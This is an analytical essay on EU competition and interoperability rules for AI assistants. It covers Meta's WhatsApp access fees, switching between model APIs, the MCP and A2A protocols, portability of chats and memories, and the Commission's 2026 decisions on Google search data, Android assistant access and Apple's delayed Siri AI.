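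Meta responded to both by charging a fee, starting in Italy on 16 February 2026 and in Brazil on 11 March, after a court there reinstated an injunction. These cases show that an access duty may achieve little without a rule on price. Meta could set its own price in Italy until May, when it stopped charging across the EEA. The Commission later added Italy to its own case.

Under its policy updated on 15 October 2026, Meta still charges general-purpose assistants for messages to users in Brazil but lets them operate for free in Türkiye from that day. Elsewhere, Meta allows them on the API only where the law requires it, so the ban remains in force in most of the world.

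### Which assistants returned

Two days after the order, Ferrari and Crofts (2026) reported in *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action* that Poke was coming back. ChatGPT returned on 13 July. The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* notes that OpenAI restored it only in the EEA, where access was free. WhatsApp had been open to rival assistants in Brazil since March, but for a fee.

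This suggests that the fee mattered even to a company as rich as OpenAI. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI may have had other reasons to stay out of Brazil, and it didn't return to Europe during Meta's free month either. But a month may have been too short to justify relaunching a product, whereas the order offered up to three years.

Copilot is a less clear case. Microsoft blamed WhatsApp's new policy for Copilot's departure, but it withdrew Copilot from other companies' messaging apps on the same day. Microsoft might have left WhatsApp even if access had been free.

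### Meta's objections and appeal

Meta's main complaint is that the Commission has let "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". When Meta made this statement in June, other businesses, such as airlines, paid for standard template messages, but their replies to customers were free, as an assistant's replies were under the order.

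The complaint became stronger on 1 October, when Meta began charging all other businesses for replies too. A travel agent in France now pays to answer a customer on WhatsApp, while OpenAI pays nothing to answer the same person. Meta introduced that charge after the order, so it created part of the inequality. Still, it is odd for an order meant to protect competition to give OpenAI better terms than a travel agent.

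The Commission could have reserved free access for small companies. That would have addressed the complaint about subsidies, but it might also have kept out ChatGPT, probably Meta AI's strongest competitor.

Meta could also argue that forced access discourages investment. The Commission answered that Meta had "already made the business and investment decision to grant access" and couldn't now claim that access would weaken its incentives. This reasoning works for WhatsApp, which Meta has already built, but less well for a company still deciding whether to open a new platform.

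Meta challenged the order in the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it on the appeal. The filing doesn't automatically suspend the order, and the court had not announced a ruling by early December.

### What price would have been lawful

The order sets a price of zero because interim measures preserve the situation from before the disputed conduct, when replies were free. That doesn't make every positive price unlawful. Schrepel found no earlier Commission order under Article 102 that set a zero price, and notes that the Commission left open what fee would be lawful.

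The simplest test is to compare the fee with the price other businesses pay for the same kind of message. Meta's fee failed this test in March, when a reply from an airline cost nothing and one from an assistant cost at least 4.9 cents. Since October, a charge would pass the same test.

But charging every business the same price can still exclude assistants. Suppose the price is 4.9 cents per reply. An airline that sends five replies about a €200 ticket pays about 25 cents, or roughly 0.1% of the fare. An assistant that earns €1.50 a month from a user and sends that user 100 replies pays €4.90, so it loses money even before paying for its model.

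Adapting the earlier margin squeeze test gives an upper limit:

highest fee per reply = (monthly revenue per user − other monthly costs per user) ÷ monthly replies per user

If the assistant in the example has €1 of other costs, it can afford 50 cents for 100 replies, or half a cent each. Meta's lowest rate was almost ten times that. With a €10 subscription and the same costs, it could afford 9 cents a reply, which is more than Meta's lowest rate but less than its highest. The same fee can therefore exclude free assistants but not paid ones.

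Regulators would also have to choose whose revenue and costs to use. Using a rival's figures could reward a badly run company, so competition law usually relies on the dominant company's own. But if Meta AI is free and brings in no direct revenue, the formula gives a limit below zero. The Commission would then have to estimate Meta's indirect earnings from it, such as those from people spending longer in Meta's apps.

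A fee based on the cost of carrying the messages would be easier to defend. Meta knows that cost and could show it to the Commission. Meta could also charge per user. Poke's maker told MLex that it was open to "reasonable" charges and preferred this form. A charge of 30 cents per user per month would equal 0.3 cents per reply in the example, and it wouldn't charge a developer more when its assistant sends three short messages instead of one long one. But the developer would pay the same for a user who sends one question a month as for one who sends a thousand.

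The Commission would probably accept a charge of a few tenths of a cent per reply if it were tied to Meta's costs and no higher than other businesses pay. It seems unlikely to accept 4.9 cents for an assistant that people use every day for free. Until the Commission sets out a method for assessing fees, Meta has to guess what it may offer. Other platform owners have a reason to charge from the day they open their platforms, because a regulator may later hold them to their first price.

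## What interoperability means for AI products

The WhatsApp dispute was about interoperability, which is the ability of products from different companies to work together and use each other's functions. It is different from both equal treatment and data portability. Slack, for example, is a workplace chat service owned by Salesforce, which also sells AI agents. If Slack lets an outside assistant search a company's messages, the two products are interoperable. If the outside assistant can search as often and as quickly as Salesforce's own AI, Slack is also treating the two assistants equally. But Slack could also treat them equally by blocking both, so a non-discrimination duty doesn't guarantee interoperability. Data portability means being able to take a copy of one's data elsewhere. A company can download its Slack archive and load it into another product, but the copy won't include later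 messages, and the other product can't use it to post replies in Slack.

Vertical interoperability links a platform with products that run on it, as when a travel site's booking tool works inside ChatGPT or an outside assistant responds to a spoken phrase on an Android phone. Horizontal interoperability links competing products of the same kind, for example by letting Claude hand a half-finished task to Gemini. Platform owners often welcome vertical connections because they make the platform more useful, at least until the owners sell a competing product. A market leader has less reason to offer horizontal connections because they make it easier for users to leave.

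### Compatible model APIs

A developer that uses GPT through OpenAI's API can often try another company's model by changing three lines of code: the web address that receives the requests, the account key and the name of the model. This works because other providers, including Google and Anthropic, accept OpenAI's request format, as does much of the software that runs open-weight models. Developers can also use routing software such as the open-source Agent Router, which the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, now hosts.

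No standards body governs OpenAI's API format, so OpenAI can change it at any time, and other providers each decide how much of it to support. Anthropic introduced its version in 2025 without prompt caching and recommended it mainly for testing. A compatible API also doesn't give anyone a right to an account. Windsurf lost most of its access to Anthropic's models in June 2025, and correctly formatted requests would not have prevented that.

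### Why switching takes more than three lines

Developers adapt their products to one model's behavior. One model may need an instruction to run the tests before it finishes, while another runs them anyway and would run them twice with the same instruction. A developer that has fine-tuned a closed model, meaning trained it further on its own examples, can usually take the examples to a new provider but not the resulting model. It has to pay for the training again, if the new provider offers fine-tuning.

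Caching also makes switching providers more expensive. Suppose a coding tool sends 100,000 tokens with each request, of which 90,000 are the same as last time. At $5 per million input tokens, the request costs 50 cents without caching. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text, it costs 9.5 cents. A new provider starts with an empty cache, so the first request there costs the full 50 cents. This hardly matters to a developer who switches once, but it can wipe out the savings from a router that picks the cheapest model at every step.

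The developer also has to find out whether the new model is good enough. Suppose it tests a legal tool on 500 questions, and the current model gets 460 right. A new model gets 430 right with the old prompts, and 465 after engineers spend a month rewriting them. A developer that spent only an afternoon testing the new model with the old prompts would have rejected a slightly better model.

Few public measurements of these costs exist, and the closest evidence comes from research on prompts. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that small formatting changes, such as spacing and punctuation, could move one open model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and that formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. Newer models are probably much less sensitive, so 76 points isn't a good estimate of what a developer would lose today, but the finding supports testing and rewriting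 prompts after switching models.

Even a developer that stays with one provider has to do some of this work, because providers withdraw old models. A developer that keeps good tests for replacing withdrawn models can also use them when changing providers.

### How the Model Context Protocol works

In the earlier Cursor example, the model asked for a file and Cursor's software opened it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, standardises how such software finds and uses outside tools. The Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes data portability, explains the exchange. If a user asks Claude what colleagues on Slack decided about a launch date, it goes roughly like this:

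1. The Claude app asks Slack's MCP server which tools it offers. One of them searches messages.
2. The app sends the model the user's question together with a description of the tools.
3. The model replies with a specially formatted request to search for "launch date".
4. The app intercepts this reply and passes the request to Slack's server.
5. The server checks the user's permissions, runs the search and returns the results. The app gives them to the model, which writes an answer.

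A shared protocol could reduce the work of connecting seven assistants to 100 services from 700 separate integrations to 107, because each company would build its own side only once.

By December 2025, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Cursor supported the protocol, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January. It doesn't give the January total, so this figure doesn't show how many calls users made.

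In December 2025, Anthropic co-founded a foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block, within the nonprofit Linux Foundation, and handed it the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under MCP's governance rules, maintainers take part as individuals and no company has a reserved seat. But the two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers who steer the specification. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules. One of them, Den Delimarsky, works at Anthropic, according to MCP's *Maintainer update* (2026). The other, David Soria Parra, co-created the protocol at Anthropic.

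Anthropic's people therefore still have a lot of influence over a formally neutral standard. But the core maintainers include employees of Amazon and OpenAI, and the open licence would let competitors develop their own version if the lead maintainers abused their veto.

### What a platform can withhold while supporting MCP

Slack announced its support for MCP on 29 May 2025 in *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025). In the same post, it told developers selling apps outside its marketplace that they would soon be limited to one request a minute for message history, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, an app could read 21,600 messages a day and would take about 15 months to copy an archive of 10 million.

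Slack's new terms also stopped Glean, which sells a search tool for company data, and other apps from storing or indexing Slack data long term, according to Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025). Slack said it was protecting customers' data. Bulk copies of workplace messages are a real risk, and Slack left customers free to build unrestricted apps for their own use. But a company might trust Glean as much as it trusts Salesforce, Slack's owner, and under the new terms it could no longer choose to let Glean store its Slack data long term.

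The MCP server that Slack released the following February works only with customers' internal apps and apps that Slack has approved for its marketplace (Slack, 2026). Slack also requires each app to have a fixed ID, limits how often it can use each tool, and lets a customer's administrators block it. A rival assistant could therefore support MCP fully and still be denied access, because the protocol doesn't specify which apps a server must accept.

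The assistant's maker has similar powers over the plugins that connect to it. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require plugins in ChatGPT's directory to offer something that ChatGPT doesn't already do. On a strict reading, a contract-checking plugin could lose its place if OpenAI built the same feature. Plugins can't sell subscriptions or other digital products, and OpenAI chooses which ones to promote through placement or suggestions. Developers also may not offer a worse version of a feature in ChatGPT than on their own sites, or charge extra for using it there. OpenAI doesn't promise in the guidelines to treat plugins as well as its own features in return.

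Anthropic's *Partnership FAQ* comes closer to a non-discrimination duty. Listing a connector (Anthropic's name for an MCP server in its directory) is free, every connector goes through the same review, and Anthropic says it doesn't recommend one over another. However, Anthropic allows rare exceptions to its terms for strategic partners, and it ranks connectors by use, which helps those that are already popular. It generally excludes connectors that move money or mainly generate images, but users can still add connectors from outside the directory.

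### Agents that hand work to each other

MCP connects an assistant to tools, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. A company's purchasing agent could read a supplier's card, ask the supplier's agent for a quote and wait for the reply, without the two companies first writing custom software to connect their agents.

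Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in August 2025. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) announced in August 2026 that the protocol was moving to the same foundation as MCP, with the backing of more than 150 organisations. Amazon, Google and Microsoft support A2A on their cloud services. Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant, Celia, to other companies' apps, and Tencent's WeChat is adopting it so that assistants on Huawei and some Android phones can start messages and calls.

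An app's owner decides which functions to put on the card, so WeChat can open its calls to an assistant and withhold other functions. An assistant's maker can also decide which agents its product looks for. The industry hasn't yet settled on one way for agents to find each other, and a company that ran the main directory could favour its own agents even if every agent used the same protocol. Mazin Gilbert, who runs the foundation, told Axios that companies "don't want just one protocol; they want the whole stack to be open" (*Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026).

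### Moving chats and memories

An assistant's chat history is the record of a user's conversations. The assistant's memory is a shorter set of facts and preferences, such as the user's job or dislike of long answers. Both make an assistant more useful over time, so a user who leaves without them has to start again.

Users still move memory between chatbots by copying and pasting. As Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* explains, Claude supplies a prompt for the user to paste into ChatGPT, which produces a summary to paste into Claude. Gemini works the same way and also accepts exported chats in files of up to 5 GB. But in April 2026 Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* listed the feature as unavailable in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK.

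The old assistant writes the summary, so its maker has some control over what the user can take. If the summary left out half of the information the assistant had about them, the user might not notice. A direct transfer in a documented format would be easier to check. The Data Transfer Initiative has written such a format for conversations, the AI Conversation Schema, but companies don't have to use it. The initiative's principles in *AI & Data Portability* would also cover personal data that customises an assistant, though not model weights or training data. In September 2026 the organisation called progress on portability "inconsistent and very incomplete".

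EU data protection law already lets people obtain the data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form, which should include the messages they typed. Regulators interpret the law as excluding conclusions the company draws from those messages, which may make up much of an assistant's memory. *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) also identifies a lack of trust between the services that would have to exchange the data as a barrier. A provider that sends years of private conversations to another company needs to know that the company is genuine and will keep the data safe.

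### Switching rights under the EU Data Act

The most relevant law for business customers is the EU's Data Act, whose rules on switching cloud services have applied since September 2025. A cloud provider can ask for no more than two months' notice and must then normally complete the move within 30 days. It must also hand over the customer's exportable data, and from 12 January 2027 it can't charge for the switch, including for moving data out (egress fees). Meyers and Bourreau support applying the ban on these charges to the cloud services that AI developers use.

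The Act defines a cloud service as on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources. That describes a model API fairly well, but the courts have not yet decided whether one qualifies. Even if it does, the Act mostly helps with the easy parts of switching. A developer could take its stored files and training examples, but probably not its fine-tuned version of a closed model, because providers can withhold material protected by intellectual property or trade secrets. Only providers of basic computing infrastructure have to help customers get equivalent results elsewhere, so the developer would still have to rewrite and retest its prompts.

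### Sharing Google's search data with AI assistants

Assistants that answer questions about current events need a search engine, and Google has far more data than its rivals on what people search for and click on. The DMA requires a gatekeeper, a company designated because it controls an important route between businesses and users, to share such data with rivals if it runs a search engine. This could make rivals' assistants less dependent on buying search results from a larger company, although it doesn't connect their products to Google's.

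Google has offered a dataset since March 2024. Its only licensee bought just a small sample, according to PPC Land's account of the European Commission's reasoning. On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a specification decision, which sets binding rules for how a gatekeeper must meet a duty under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The Commission did not find that Google had broken the law.

| | Google's earlier offer | The Commission's decision |
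|---|---|---|
| Searches included | Only those that at least 30 signed-in users had typed identically | Most searches without rare terms or unusual length, in groups of at least 1,000 users |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | As little as seven days |
| Length of access | Up to three years | Up to five years for each recipient |
| Price | About €1.6 million to €9.9 million per quarter for the whole EEA | Google's extra costs plus a limited return on capital |
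| AI chatbots | Excluded | Eligible if they offer web search |

Google's old filter removed at least 90% of distinct searches. Rivals already see plenty of common searches, so the filter removed much of the data they needed most.

Google argued that chatbots are virtual assistants, not search engines. The Commission replied that the legal definition of a search engine covers any service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any form. It found that the search component of a chatbot crawls, indexes and ranks pages as other search engines do. This reasoning is convincing for a company building its own index. An assistant that only forwards questions to someone else's search engine would have less use for the data, since it has no ranking of its own to improve.

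A recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU. It must also have operated there for two years or, if it is newer, have raised more than €50 million. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* also requires the recipient to pass an independent audit before getting the data, and bars it from using the data to train general-purpose AI models or to copy Google's results systematically.

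The price of the data is based on the cost of sharing it, including the cost of preparing it for all recipients. If that preparation initially costs €5 million and ten companies are due to get access, each pays €500,000 towards it, as does any company that joins later. Google's earlier prices rose with the buyer's revenue, but under this split a small search engine pays the same share as OpenAI. The Commission partly offsets this by allowing an extra margin in exceptional cases, such as for very large recipients, but never for small and medium-sized companies.

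Privacy is the strongest objection. In April Google said its security team took less than two hours to link searches to named people under the draft rules. The Commission has since revised and tested the rules, so Google's result doesn't establish that the final version is unsafe. The Commission can reopen the decision if later tests reveal a weakness. Google has until January 2027 to set its price for the data, and until then it will be hard to tell whether rivals want it on these terms.

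### Whether open protocols are enough

MCP and A2A spread without a legal mandate, and direct competitors support both. Their developers can also change them quickly. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers redesigned it so that any available server could handle any request, which helped services cope with rising traffic. A law fixing the 2025 version in place might have delayed this change. Meyers and Bourreau also warn that technical barriers to switching are often side effects of useful new features, so rules against those barriers could discourage the features. For usage history, they prefer an industry-led project.

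In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) argue that targeted rules may be needed to keep platforms' data available. They cite open banking rules in the EU and the UK, which required banks to share customers' data through secure APIs. They would also require AI applications to make their memory of a user available to other companies' applications through MCP. Anthropic currently forbids connectors in its directory from extracting Claude's memory or chat history. This protects users from malicious connectors, but it also stops a rival assistant from using a connector to import Claude's memory of a user who wants to switch. Requiring the user's explicit permission and vetting the recipient could address much of the danger.

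The Bennett School (2025) warned that companies now building on shared protocols may later try to lock users in through their personal data. Slack's announcement is good evidence for this concern, since the company adopted an open protocol and restricted outside apps on the same day.

Companies have agreed on technical formats well enough that lawmakers have little reason to choose one, but they have been less willing to give up control over which outside products can connect and how much data those products receive. A rule could leave the format to industry and require a powerful platform to give outside products, with the customer's permission, the same data and rate limits as its own AI. Under such a rule, Slack, if it were powerful enough to be covered, could still require an outside search tool to pass a security audit, but it couldn't limit an audited tool to one request a minute while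 agents from Salesforce, its owner, searched freely.

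## Equal access to phone functions: the EU decision on Android

The EU already has a rule like this for phones. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give other companies' products free and "effective interoperability" with the operating system features its own products use. On 16 July 2026, the same day as its decision on search data, the European Commission adopted another specification decision that applies Article 6(7) to AI assistants on Android. It covers 11 features, many of which Google had kept almost entirely for Gemini.

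Unlike the competition law behind the WhatsApp order, Article 6(7) applies without proof of dominance or of harm to competition. Google has had to comply with it since March 2024, but it doesn't mention wake words or AI models, so the Commission had to specify what it requires for assistants. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the measures are binding, like those on search data, but that this procedure can't lead to a fine. In March 2025, the Commission used the same procedure to tell Apple how to open iPhones to other companies' connected devices.

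### Why an assistant depends on the operating system

A phone's operating system normally keeps apps apart. One app can't freely read another's data or press its buttons, and the system may stop an app that the user isn't looking at. These restrictions protect people from malicious software and hardly affect an assistant that only answers typed questions. But an assistant that carries out tasks in other apps needs the operating system to give it access to them.

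In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the think tank Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) adds that most people carry only one phone, so the developer of an assistant that works badly on that phone has no other good way to reach them. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. They can still install a rival assistant as an ordinary app, so Scott Morton calls the foreclosure substantial but not absolute.

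Suppose someone is cooking and asks their phone, which is across the kitchen with its screen off, to order "the usual" from a Thai restaurant. The assistant has to hear the request, find out what the usual is, place the order and have enough computing power to do all this. In *Keeping the Gate* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), the legal scholar Alba Ribera Martínez argues that a gap at any one of these stages would make fair competition with Gemini unrealistic.

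### Calling the assistant

An Android phone listens for "Hey Google" on a dedicated signal-processing chip, which can run while the screen is off. Google had closed this chip to other companies, so a user who preferred ChatGPT had to open the app by hand. The decision lets rivals have their own wake words, which must work even when the phone is on standby or saving battery. Google must later let several assistants listen at once, so that a user could call one for food and another for directions.

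Users can also open an assistant by holding down the home button or the navigation bar. Google reserved this gesture for Gemini and its Circle to Search tool, which also received whatever was on the screen. If a user had a restaurant menu open, Gemini could read it immediately, while a rival opened as an ordinary app couldn't see it. Google must now let users open a rival assistant with the same gesture and let that assistant use what is on the screen.

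### Finding out what "the usual" means

The cook's earlier orders may be in the delivery app's records or in old confirmation emails. AppSearch, a central Android service, lets an assistant search data that different apps have stored on the phone. According to Scott Morton, Google tied AppSearch to the role of default assistant, which only one product can hold at a time. A rival therefore couldn't use AppSearch alongside Gemini.

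The decision gives rivals this central access even if Gemini remains the default. The access covers only data that the apps and the user have chosen to share with assistants. A delivery company that doesn't want any assistant to see its order history can still withhold it.

Rivals will also be able to make suggestions without waiting for a request, as Google's Magic Cue feature does. With the user's consent, an assistant could combine the time, the phone's location and a chat about dinner, then offer to place the user's usual order. Google must also give rivals the same live access as its own services to the microphone, camera, screen and speakers, under the same consent conditions.

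### Placing the order

An assistant can place the order in two ways. The simpler way works if the delivery company has used App Functions, an Android system that lets an app offer actions for assistants to call directly. The assistant supplies the dish and the address, and the app places the order, much as a tool carries out a request under MCP. Google must open this system, previously open to Gemini but not to its rivals, to rival assistants and make actions available in eight of its own apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps.

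If the delivery app offers no such action, an assistant can operate the app as a person would. Android's Computer Control opens the app in a separate virtual window, reads the screen and makes the selections while the user does something else. Google had reserved this feature for its own services too. It must now let rivals use the feature, but it may first require them to obtain a safety and privacy certification, as it may for four other sensitive features.

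Rivals must also be able to change system settings. The assistant could then pause the cook's music to ask whether the order should include rice.

### On-device models and running in the background

Google preinstalls Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the phone and can recognise speech or summarise text without an internet connection. Scott Morton describes AICore, the system that runs it, as reserved for Google's services. The European Commission says outside apps could already use the preinstalled models covered by the decision, and that the decision adds a guarantee of equal performance. Rivals can also install their own models, run them under the same hardware conditions as Google's and let other apps share them.

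An assistant also needs to keep working when the user does something else. If someone orders food through a rival's assistant and switches to another app before the restaurant confirms, Android might stop the assistant halfway through the order. Google must apply the same published rules on running in the background to rivals' apps as to its own.

### Duties that apply to every feature

Google must provide all of this free of charge, including on Android phones from other manufacturers, and rivals' access must be as effective as that of Google's own services. Google must also document the features, let developers test them and give technical help.

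Some of these duties block ways Google could technically comply while keeping rivals at a disadvantage. Google can't make rivals depend on harder settings or extra steps. If Gemini needs one tap to get microphone access, a rival shouldn't need five taps and two warnings. Scott Morton notes that platforms have used burdensome permissions to defeat earlier remedies. Google also can't reserve a feature for the default assistant, so a user can try a rival for one task and keep Gemini for everything else.

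When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must make the function available to rivals at the same time as to its own services. For example, if Gemini became able to split a restaurant bill through Computer Control, Google would have to give rivals that ability on the same day. This duty may cause disputes over what counts as a new feature. A wholly new feature falls outside the decision and under the general wording of Article 6(7), so Google has some reason to describe an improvement as a new feature.

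### What changed between April and July

The Commission published a draft on 27 April and changed it after hearing from Google and other companies.

| | April draft | July decision |
|---|---|---|
| Most features | By 1 January 2027 | By 1 August 2027, with Android 18 |
| Wake words | In two stages, by 1 January and 1 July 2027 | By 1 August 2027, but several at once only by 1 August 2028 |
| Separate features | 13 | 11 |
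| Technical means | APIs specified for more of the features | More freedom for Google to choose how it provides the same functions |
| Public versions of Google's reports | Five kinds, each when due | One kind when due, the others if the Commission asks |

The seven-month delay matters because the leading companies in this market can change places within a year. Google can also keep using the features for Gemini while it builds access for everyone else.

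Ribera Martínez counts 12 surviving features, one more than the Commission. The extra one is "integration with first-party services", which let an assistant retrieve information from services such as Google's own. She treats it as surviving under the name "features for access to resources", but the Commission uses that name as the heading for the on-device models and background running. The Commission has no separate entry for first-party services and lists access to Google's apps under App Functions and similar tools. Eleven is therefore the better count, although some of the access that the twelfth feature covered survives.

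Both counts leave out proactive suggestions. According to the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026), the draft would have let any outside app contribute to these suggestions and display them. Under the final decision, rival assistants can still make their own suggestions. The change may matter more to makers of ordinary apps, such as a train company that wanted to show users their tickets at the right moment.

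The looser wording on APIs could make the decision harder to apply. For wake words, the draft required Google to create or open an API through which rivals could register the sound of their phrase. The final text requires only that rivals be able to register it. An outside developer can call a named API and compare the result with Google's documentation, but testing whether two products work equally well is harder. If Gemini responds 97 of the 100 times its wake word is spoken and a rival responds 90 of 100 times, the cause may be Android or the rival's own sound model.

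Even the draft had no measurable performance standard for wake words, as Wolters Kluwer noted at the time. The 2025 decision on Apple, by contrast, set figures for the speed of a Wi-Fi connection. But flexible wording also has an advantage, because engineers may find a better method before Android 18 comes out, and a decision that prescribed the old method could hold them back.

### Whether early opening prevents a repeat of search

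Scott Morton strongly supported the April draft. She argued that Google is repeating with assistants what it did with search. In 2024 an American court found that Google had unlawfully maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying Apple about 36% of the revenue from searches in Apple's products to be the default there. Google also required makers of certified Android phones to preinstall its search and put it on the home screen. Rivals received too few searches to improve their products, which made it even harder for them to win users.

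If Gemini is the only assistant that can order a meal by voice, Google will be the only assistant developer to learn how people ask for meals and where the orders go wrong. Scott Morton fears that the market could tip toward Google before an ordinary antitrust case ends. Such cases are slow. PPC Land reports that on 2 July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed a €4.125 billion fine over Google's older Android practices, eight years after the Commission's original decision.

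The argument about timing is convincing, but the comparison with search is less exact. ChatGPT became the best-known assistant without deep access to Android, and Scott Morton accepts that competition among assistants may be stronger than it was in the early years of search. But ChatGPT won its users mainly by answering questions and helping them write, so its success is weak evidence about whether it could compete with Gemini at operating a phone.

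The decision also lets Google keep using part of its search strategy. Phone makers may still choose which assistant to preinstall and make the default, and may sell that position. Google could therefore lose its exclusive access to the wake-word chip and still pay to make its assistant the one most people see first. A rival would have equal access to the phone's functions but would still have to persuade people to install its assistant.

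Scott Morton also expects the rules to attract AI investment to Europe, which receives 6% of global funding for AI startups, against 61% for the United States. This seems doubtful because access depends on the phone user's location, not the developer's. OpenAI can offer a ChatGPT wake word in Lyon without moving there, so a French startup gets a more open home market but no advantage over OpenAI.

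### Google's appeal and the objections on cost and innovation

On 29 September Google confirmed that it had challenged both July decisions in the EU's General Court. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google objects to the decisions because they would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks. Google also argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). As in Meta's case, the appeal doesn't automatically suspend the Android decision.

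Anyone can offer an assistant as an Android app, but such an app couldn't use the wake-word chip or Computer Control, so this openness doesn't address the Commission's point about them. And if rivals already had most of what they needed, Google would have to change little to comply.

In response to the draft, Apple (2026) objected that an operating system has to share out limited battery and processing power, and that several assistants listening and running models at once would make this harder. For example, if two assistants each keep a 3 GB model loaded on a phone with 8 GB of memory, only 2 GB remains for everything else. But the decision only requires equal conditions, so Google could set a memory limit as long as it applied to Gemini too. The Commission adds that manufacturers won't need to install extra hardware, and that Google can't make them do the work of opening the features.

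The objection that the rules discourage innovation is stronger. They require Google to provide access "free of charge", which is a price of zero, although Scott Morton writes that they don't impose prices. If Google spends two years building a way for assistants to operate apps, it has to give the result to OpenAI on the first day. Apple calls this free-riding and says that on-device models "cost billions of dollars to develop". The Washington think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), describes the general duties as a form of public utility regulation and argues that the draft would reduce the incentive to innovate across Android.

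Google has to share only the on-device models that are part of Android and that outside apps could already use, not the larger Gemini models in its data centres. It can still make Gemini better than its rivals at understanding a request or planning a task, and it also benefits if Android becomes more useful. But it would have less reason to invest in functions that are valuable mainly because only Gemini has them. It might also build more of these functions into Gemini's own app or its data centres, where Article 6(7) may not apply.

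Apple and ITIF also argue that the Commission went beyond the law. ITIF objects that the measures promote competition in AI services, which are separate from the operating system. This objection is weak because Article 6(7) exists to help services that depend on an operating system. Apple argues more narrowly that the article covers features Google's own services already have and doesn't require Google to create new ones. The duty to run several companies' wake words at once might be open to this challenge. The Commission could answer that a rival isn't on equal terms if its wake phrase works only when "Hey Google" is switched off.

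### Why Siri AI is missing from European iPhones

Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, is the main evidence that duties of this kind can delay products in Europe. When Apple introduced it in June 2026, the company said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that it wouldn't come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. EU users would get it on Macs and Vision headsets, whose operating systems aren't designated under the DMA.

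Apple and the Commission blame each other for the delayed EU rollout. Apple said the Commission had refused its plan to introduce safe support for other assistants over 18 months. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). Regnier said "absolutely nothing in the DMA" prevented a launch. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the dispute with EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen on 30 June, but they did not resolve it (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*). In mid-August the two sides were still giving different explanations for the delay (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*).

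The DMA doesn't ban Siri AI, as Regnier says, but launching it in Europe would oblige Apple to give rivals the same access to the iPhone. Apple can avoid this by keeping the assistant off European iPhones. Article 6(7) requires equal treatment with the gatekeeper's own services, so Apple doesn't have to share a feature that none of its services has in Europe. If Apple does that, European iPhone owners get neither Siri AI nor a rival with the same abilities.

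The Commission refused Apple more time because no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. Rival assistants on Android will also lack an equal chance until August 2027, because Google may keep Gemini's features running while it opens them to others. The difference may be justified, since Gemini's features were already on people's phones and removing them would have hurt users. Still, a company that launches first and opens up later seems to do better than one that asks for more time before launching.

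Apple's compromise was to put its own system agent between rival assistants and the phone. ChatGPT would send Apple's agent a request to find the cook's last order or place a new one, and the agent would check the request and carry it out. This would expose less private data to outsiders, but a rival could never operate an iPhone better than Apple's agent did, and Apple could see what its rivals' users were asking for.

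Siri AI also relies on Google's Gemini models, for which Apple reportedly pays about $1 billion a year. Scott Morton argues that using another company's model doesn't exempt Apple from Article 6(7), since Apple still decides what the assistant may do on the phone. She wants the Commission to investigate Apple's agreement with Google separately, because it could result in Google's models running the built-in assistants on both of Europe's main phone systems. She also expects Apple to give in soon, as buyers turn to Android phones that offer a choice of capable assistants. But the Android changes aren't due until the summer of 2027, so Apple will face little of that pressure before then.

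## AI answers and rankings that favour the owner's products

Even if rival assistants get equal access to a phone, each assistant's owner still influences which products it recommends. Gemini could answer a request for a flight with a link to Google Flights or to a rival travel site, and ChatGPT could recommend OpenAI's Codex or Cursor to a programmer looking for a coding tool. Favouring the owner's product over a comparable one is also self-preferencing, even if the rival has full access to the model and the phone. The EU's main rule against self-preferencing covers search rankings, but how far it applies to AI-written answers is unsettled.

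### What a written answer leaves out

A search engine returns a ranked list, so if Google Flights comes first and a rival comes fifth, anyone can record the positions, repeat the search and look for a pattern. The rival also remains on the page, where a determined user can find it.

An assistant often makes a single recommendation. If it suggests Google Flights, the user can't tell whether a rival was a close second or wasn't considered at all. An assistant could also name three travel sites but describe only its owner's as reliable. Both the recommendation and the wording can change each time someone asks, so one biased reply is weak evidence that the assistant consistently favours its owner's products.

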